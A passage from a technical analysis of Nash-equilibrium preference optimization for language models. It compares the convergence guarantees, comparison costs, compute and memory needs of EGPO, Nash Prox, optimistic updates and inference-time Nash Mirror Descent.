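Under these assumptions and with exact gradients, the suboptimality falls geometrically to a floor that depends on how well the network can represent the solution. The assumptions hold for tabular softmax policies and for some richer families where every parameter change noticeably affects the policy. Large networks probably violate this condition, because many changes to their weights have almost no effect.

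### How much penalty the proof needs

The condition βm ≥ G² limits the guarantee to games in which the penalty keeps the policy very close to the reference. For tabular softmax policies, G² is 1/2, and if the equilibrium is uniform, m is at most β/|Y|. The condition then requires β to be at least √(|Y|/2), which is 2.2 for ten responses and 22 for 1,000. At β = 22, training can change the odds of one response against another by at most about 5% relative to the reference.

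Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the condition is necessary or an artifact of the proof. It is unnecessary near the equilibrium of a tabular game. Because A is skew-symmetric, the part of a very small step that comes from the game leaves the Euclidean distance between the logits and their equilibrium values unchanged. The penalty reduces this distance for any positive β, so small enough steps converge. In simulations with a small β, they found that suboptimality can rise during training, which they take as evidence for the condition, but a step size too large for the penalty would have the same effect.

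A network may really need a minimum penalty, as in the earlier example with shared weights.

### The cost in comparisons

With noisy comparisons, self-play policy gradient uses a step size proportional to 1/t and a batch size proportional to t in round t. The suboptimality then falls like 1/t, so reducing it to ε takes about 1/ε rounds and, because the batches grow, about 1/ε² comparisons. These rates are for tabular policies and a single prompt.

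The rate is worse with many prompts. The log-ratio between the policy and the reference can be extremely large for some prompts, so Tiapkin and colleagues clip the factor in front of the gradient at a threshold M. With a single prompt, M only has to grow like log(1/ε), but with many prompts it may have to grow like 1/√ε. Since the variance of the gradient is proportional to M², the algorithm then needs about 1/ε² rounds and 1/ε⁴ comparisons. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, it needs 100 million comparisons instead of 10,000. The better rate returns if the reference never makes responses too unlikely, but this condition is hard for a language model to meet.

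Tiapkin and colleagues argue that the batches have to grow because suboptimality compares the policy with the best response to it, which changes at every step. In their proof, the noise contributes a term proportional to the step size, whereas in ordinary optimization the term is proportional to the square of the step size. They note that the floor in the EGPO theorem implicitly requires growing batches too.

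The argument seems too strong for tabular policies. Suboptimality is a smooth function of the logits, so we can expand its value after a noisy step around the point the exact step would have reached. The term linear in the noise averages to zero, and the next term is proportional to the squared step size. Under the same condition on β, a constant batch size therefore gives an expected suboptimality of order 1/t, so reaching an expected suboptimality of ε takes about 1/ε comparisons. The theorem of Tiapkin and colleagues is stronger in one respect, because it holds with high probability and not only on average.

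### The proximal outer loop

Tiapkin and colleagues remove the lower bound on β by adding an outer loop based on the proximal point method. Round k of this loop starts from a policy π_k and adds a second penalty, β₂ times the KL divergence from π_k. The two penalties act like a single penalty of strength β + β₂ whose reference is a geometric mixture of π_ref and π_k. Self-play policy gradient approximately solves this easier game, and the solution becomes π_{k+1}.

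A large enough β₂ satisfies the condition on the total penalty for any β. If the inner solutions are accurate, the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium falls by a factor of at least 1 + β/(2β₂) per outer round. With ten responses, β = 0.1 and a total penalty of 2.2, about 200 outer rounds are enough to reduce the divergence a hundredfold.

For a fixed β, the total number of comparisons grows with 1/ε at the same rates as before. But inaccurate inner solutions cost more as β falls. The bound on suboptimality multiplies the inner error, measured as the squared gradient that remains, by

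2 + 2/β³ + (6 + 4β₂)/β²,

which is about 3,500 in this example and about 2 million at β = 0.01.

The method still converges to the regularized equilibrium, so the regularization bias remains. Reducing β to approach the original game would increase the 1/β³ factor.

The first version of the paper, from May 2025, analyzed Mirror Prox instead. Mirror Prox approximates each outer round with two best responses. This requires β₂ to stay above a constant even as β falls, just as EGPO's step size has to stay below a constant. For a neural network, each best response is a nested optimization problem, which Tiapkin and colleagues consider infeasible to solve exactly. The revised analysis allows gradient steps to solve it approximately.

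### Nash Prox

The practical version, Nash Prox, merges the inner and outer loops. It takes gradient steps on an IPO-style loss with two anchors: the fixed reference and a target model that slowly follows the policy. After each step, the target's weights become

θ_target ← (1 − κ) θ_target + κθ.

A target with κ = 0.01 takes about 100 steps to catch up with the policy, which corresponds to about 100 inner steps per outer round. Tiapkin and colleagues lower κ during training, so the target moves more and more slowly.

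The rock-paper-scissors example shows why a lagging anchor can stop the cycling. As the policy rotates, the anchor trails behind it and pulls it towards the inside of the circle. For small steps, this inward pull is proportional to η, while extragradient's correction is proportional to η².

With η = 0.1, no reference penalty, β₂ = 1 and κ = 0.05, and a tabular policy with uniform sampling and exact gradients, the moving anchor reduces a small deviation to 1% of its initial size in about 3,700 rounds. Extragradient takes about 11,000 rounds and computes two gradients in each. At η = 0.8, extragradient converges faster. Neural networks usually train with small steps, so a moving anchor may suit them better than a look-ahead step.

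### Tests of Nash Prox

Tiapkin and colleagues first compared the methods on a synthetic game in which a neural policy receives a random matrix as its prompt and selects from a fixed list of responses. The prompt determines the preferences, which generally do not fit a Bradley–Terry model. They averaged the suboptimality over 25 random seeds and set β₂ to ten times β for Nash Prox.

Nash Prox reached the lowest suboptimality. EGPO's two steps did not stabilize training, and online DPO, which assumes the Bradley–Terry model, diverged. Suboptimality sometimes rose during training for all the baselines.

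This is the most direct evidence so far that a look-ahead step can fail to stabilize a network. However, it comes from the developers of a rival method, who used one family of synthetic games. Zhou and colleagues likewise found their own method best. An independent comparison would have to tune each method equally carefully.

The second test used Gemma-3-4B, an open language model from Google. Tiapkin and colleagues first fine-tuned it on example responses, then trained it with each method except EGPO, which they left out because of its running time. A preference model built on Gemma-2-2B served as the judge during training. For the final evaluation, they used a larger judge, Gemma-3-27B, so a policy that only exploited the training judge's mistakes would have gained less.

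| Win rate of | against the fine-tuned model (%) | against online DPO (%) | against online IPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3 | – | 52.8 |
| Online IPO | 93.6 | 47.2 | – |
| Nash Prox | 94.3 | 53.4 | 56.3 |

Nash Prox's leads over online DPO and online IPO are too large to attribute to the choice of test prompts, since the 99.9% confidence intervals for comparisons between trained models are ±1.7 points. However, these intervals presumably do not cover differences between training runs. In experiments by Nan and colleagues on a different benchmark, the standard deviation across runs was often between one and three points. Variation of that size would make Nash Prox's lead over online DPO less certain than the interval alone suggests.

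Nash Prox differs from online IPO mainly in its second anchor, so comparing them isolates the anchor's effect fairly well. But the comparison does not show that the anchor helped by preventing cycles. The anchor also keeps the policy from changing too quickly, which could help even if every response had a fixed score. Online DPO, which assumes such scores, beat online IPO, so cyclic preferences probably mattered little in this test.

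## What the look-ahead step costs for a language model

Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO out of their language-model test because it would have taken too long. Some of that time is unavoidable because extragradient needs win rates against a policy that does not exist until halfway through the update. The rest comes from the software, and a better implementation could avoid it.

### Responses, comparisons and gradients per update

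The table counts what each method needs for one prompt, using the smallest batch its loss allows. Plain self-play with the IPO loss is the first half of an EGPO round. It needs a pair of responses, an opponent's response, two comparisons and one gradient. Zhou and colleagues also give a form for pairs drawn from the current policy that needs only two responses and one comparison, because each response serves as the other's opponent.

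| Method | Responses | Comparisons | Gradients | Extra state to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play, separate opponent | 3 | 2 | 1 | None |
| Plain self-play, pair from the policy | 2 | 1 | 1 | None |
| EGPO | 6 | 4 | 2 | Starting weights |
| ONPO | 2 | 1 | Two fits of several steps each | Base policy |
| Optimistic update with a stored gradient | 3 | 2 | 1 | Last gradient |
| Optimistic update of Chen and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 2 | Starting weights, last batch |
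| Nash Prox | 2 | 1 | 1 | Target weights |

EGPO needs exactly twice as many responses and comparisons as plain self-play with a separate opponent. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for designs that need fewer samples. In principle, EGPO could draw each pair from the policy whose win rates it needs, which would require only four responses and two comparisons. The probabilities of rare responses would then change more slowly, as they do in other methods that sample from the current policy.

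When the policy is a table, the optimistic update requires only one new gradient per round. With a neural network, the previous round's gradient was computed at different weights, and the derivatives of the log-probabilities have changed since then. Chen and colleagues therefore compute two gradients per round at the same weights, one against the previous trial policy and one against the new one. The first can reuse stored responses and judgments, so it adds only computation. With small steps, the derivatives change little between rounds, so reusing the old gradient would probably work, but storing it takes as much memory as storing the weights.

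If people judge the responses, the comparisons are likely to be the largest expense. EGPO also has to pause midway through every update for new judgments, so 1,000 updates require 2,000 sequential batches of comparisons. ONPO collects one batch per round, and Zhang and colleagues run it for only a few rounds, so human judges could realistically take part.

### Time per round

How long these steps take depends on the hardware. For a rough estimate, suppose the model and the judge each have 8 billion parameters, responses are 500 tokens long, and each GPU reads 3 terabytes per second from memory and sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Generating one token requires reading all 16 GB of weights, which takes about 5 milliseconds. A full response therefore takes at least 2.7 seconds, but generating a few dozen at once takes hardly any longer. Judging and training process all the tokens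 of a text in parallel, so how long they take depends mainly on the amount of arithmetic.

With eight prompts per GPU, a round of plain self-play with a separate opponent then takes about 4.6 seconds:

- 2.7 seconds to generate the responses
- 0.6 seconds to judge them
- 1.3 seconds to compute the gradient, including a pass through the reference model

EGPO takes about 9.2 seconds. Generating its second pair of responses early saves almost no time. That pair could come from the starting policy, which leaves only one of the six responses that has to come from the trial model, but generating that one response still takes another 2.7 seconds.

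Computing a second gradient on an existing batch, as Chen and colleagues do, adds 1.3 seconds, or 28%. Nash Prox has to run the target model on each pair, which adds about 0.3 seconds. ONPO's second fit takes as long as its first, so the percentage it adds depends on how many gradient steps each fit includes.

These figures underestimate generation time, since a batch usually has to wait for its longest response. When generation is slower, reusing a batch for a second gradient lengthens the round by a smaller percentage. With 64 prompts per GPU, the gradient takes about half of the round, so a second one makes the round about 50% longer.

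### Memory for a model with 8 billion parameters

Training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model with Adam typically takes 128 GB, not counting activations. The 16-bit weights and their gradients take 16 GB each, a 32-bit master copy of the weights takes 32 GB, and Adam's two running averages take 64 GB. A frozen reference model adds 16 GB.

EGPO also has to restore its starting weights after the trial step. A 16-bit copy takes 16 GB, but restoring the master weights from it would lose most of the training. For weights around 0.01, neighbouring values in the usual 16-bit format are about 6 × 10⁻⁵ apart. At the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ that Zhou and colleagues use, a typical Adam step is about a hundred times smaller than that, so rounding would erase it. A safe copy needs 32 bits per weight, or 32 GB in total. The same problem affects Nash Prox's target model, whose weights change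 even more slowly than the policy's.

A better implementation needs no extra copy. The trial policy only has to generate text, so the program can overwrite the 16-bit weights with it and restore them afterwards from the untouched master copy.

Copying Adam's running averages so that the trial step doesn't change the originals takes another 64 GB. The program can avoid this copy too, by computing the trial step from the current averages one layer at a time and discarding the updated values. Alternatively, both steps can share one set of averages, which saves memory but mixes the trial gradients into the real steps.

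Low-rank adapters make these costs almost disappear. In a model with the layout of Llama-3-8B, rank-16 adapters on every linear layer have about 42 million parameters:

| Extra copy | All weights | Rank-16 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 16 GB | 0.08 GB |
| 32-bit weights | 32 GB | 0.17 GB |
| Adam's running averages in 32 bits | 64 GB | 0.34 GB |

### Reported running times

Tiapkin and colleagues estimate that EGPO and Nash-MD would each have taken on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration in their setting, or about five days on eight GPUs, but they did not measure either figure. They attribute Nash-MD's slowness mainly to sampling from a geometric mixture, which requires running two models for every token. They attribute EGPO's slowness to the reference implementation, which repeatedly moves the optimizer state off the GPU and back.

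That overhead seems avoidable. Tiapkin and colleagues train rank-16 adapters on a model with 4 billion parameters, so Adam's running averages should take up at most a few hundred megabytes. Moving that much data should take a small fraction of a second, and the averages could instead stay on the GPU. Their estimate is a good reason to avoid the existing code, but it is little evidence about the overhead of extragradient itself.

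In simulations by Chen and colleagues, nested methods took three to ten times as long as EGPO. The number of gradient steps can roughly explain the difference. ONPO runs two fits of ten steps per round, so it computes 20 gradients, compared with EGPO's two. But the simulations generated no text, and ONPO could need less compute than EGPO with a language model, which does have to generate text.

### When the second gradient pays

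Extragradient saves computation if it needs fewer than half as many rounds as plain self-play. In rock-paper-scissors with a penalty and exact win rates, plain self-play at its best step size multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by 1/√(1 + 12β²) per gradient. The table compares how many gradients different methods need to reduce such a deviation to 1% of its initial size. The optimistic update here applies the penalty the same way EGPO does.

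| Method and step size | Gradients at β = 0.1 | Gradients at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play at its best step size (1.07 and 0.12) | 81 | 7,700 |
| EGPO, η = 0.8 | 81 | 268 |
| EGPO at its best step size (about 2.7 and 2.5) | 17 | 52 |
| EGPO at the largest step in its convergence theorem (0.14) | 610 | 4,000 |
| Optimistic update, η = 0.8 | 39 | 122 |

At η = 0.8, EGPO needs about as many gradients as plain self-play when β = 0.1, and about 1/29 as many when β = 0.01. This advantage depends heavily on large steps. At the largest step size that Zhou and colleagues' theorem allows, EGPO needs over seven times as many gradients as plain self-play when β = 0.1, and about half as many when β = 0.01. EGPO's best step sizes exceed even the higher limit of Cen and colleagues, and may work only close to equilibrium.

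In this game, EGPO and plain self-play need the same number of gradients when η is roughly nine times β. The ratio is higher for weaker cycles. The three-judge cycle from the first section is a third as strong, which raises the ratio about ninefold, to about 80. At β = 0.01 and η = 0.8, EGPO needs 835 gradients in that cycle and plain self-play needs 857, so EGPO has almost no advantage.

The optimistic update has a lower threshold because it makes about as much progress per round with half as many gradients. For a language model, this advantage is clearest when the program can reuse the stored gradient. If the program has to recompute it, the optimistic update still avoids generating and judging responses a second time.

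### Noise and short runs

When win rates are noisy, larger steps require more comparisons. To keep the logits in rock-paper-scissors within a typical distance of 0.1 from equilibrium, EGPO with β = 0.01 and η = 0.8 needs about 500 comparisons per response in each of its two steps. Even so, it reaches this accuracy with about an eighth of the total comparisons that plain self-play needs, so noise alone does not remove its advantage.

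A language-model run usually gets only a handful of comparisons for each prompt, so it has to average out the noise over many small steps. This removes the advantage of looking ahead, because the look-ahead correction shrinks with the square of the step size η. At β = 0.01, EGPO saves comparisons over plain self-play only if η is above roughly 0.1. As η approaches zero, EGPO needs twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy. These per-prompt figures could overstate the problem, because comparisons from similar prompts may help through the network's shared weights.

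The look-ahead step also has little to correct in a short run. Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, play takes about 27 rounds to complete a cycle at η = 0.8. After three rounds without a penalty, plain self-play has increased a small deviation from equilibrium by 8%, while extragradient has reduced it by 8%. Zhang and colleagues trained for three to five rounds, though their nominal step size was far too large for this analysis to apply. Most of the improvement in so few rounds probably comes from learning to avoid bad responses, which plain self-play does just as well with half as many gradients.

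### Solving the game for one prompt at a time

The second gradient is expensive because a language model has to generate new text before anyone can measure the win rates. With a fixed list of responses, we can buy all the comparisons once and compute every later gradient from the stored table. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, use this approach to choose a response to each prompt without training the model. Their algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, works as follows:

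1. Sample N responses from the model.
2. Have a preference model compare every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons.
3. Start from a uniform policy over the N responses and run the same two-step optimistic update as ONPO on the stored table.
4. Average the policies from all rounds and draw the response from this average.

With N = 64, this takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt. The updates take almost no compute, since each gradient is the product of a 64 × 64 matrix and a vector. Extragradient's second gradient would take just as little. Each policy is only 64 numbers, so the algorithm can return the average policy and rely on that average's 1/T guarantee.

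Hosseini and colleagues also solve the sampled game directly by linear programming, a method they call Best-of-Nash. Once the comparisons are done, its running time grows quickly with N, while that of Nash Mirror Descent hardly changes. At N = 64, both running times should be small compared with the time needed for the 2,016 comparisons.

Comparing all pairs of responses at inference time takes little compute only for a small number of prompts. If responses are 500 tokens long and the preference model is as large as the language model, the preference model processes 63 times as many tokens as the language model generates. An EGPO run of 1,000 updates with 64 prompts each uses 256,000 comparisons, and the same number would cover only 127 prompts at inference time. A smaller preference model reduces the compute, and Hosseini and colleagues got similar results on a summarization task with 8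 billion and 0.4 billion parameters. They also suggest choosing which pairs to compare.

### What the guarantee covers

Nash Mirror Descent has a duality gap of at most 5εC for a given prompt, and Best-of-Nash has a gap of at most 3εC. Here ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the base model. The coverage constant C is 1/π_ref(y), where y is the base model's least likely response. Both bounds require N to be at least 4C log(2/ε).

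These conditions are very restrictive for text. C is at least the number of possible responses, because the least likely response has at most an equal share of the probability. Even if the judge's error is only 0.01, a sample of 64 satisfies the condition only when there are at most three possible responses. For three equally likely responses, the bound for Nash Mirror Descent is then 0.15. For free text, C is so large that the bound is uninformative.

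A better algorithm would not remove the dependence on C. Hosseini and colleagues construct games with equally likely responses in which every algorithm that relies on the same imperfect judge can end up with a gap of at least εC/(2√2), because the judge may be wrong about exactly the few comparisons that decide the equilibrium. In practice, a model's likely responses may matter much more than its least likely ones, so the bound could be far too pessimistic. On 100 prompts, both methods outperformed a version of the same small model fine-tuned with Nash-MD-PG. But neither can find a good response that the base model rarely produces, and Hosseini and colleagues accept that fine-tuning is still necessary in that case.

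Their sampled tables also indicate how often a game over responses to a single prompt requires randomizing. For each table of 64 responses, they checked whether the response with the highest average win rate also beat each of the others by majority. It did in 73.8% of the games, which therefore do not need a look-ahead step. At most 26.2% of the games had no response that beat all the others, because a response can do so narrowly without having the highest average win rate. Some of the cycles may also come from errors in the preference model rather than disagreements among people.
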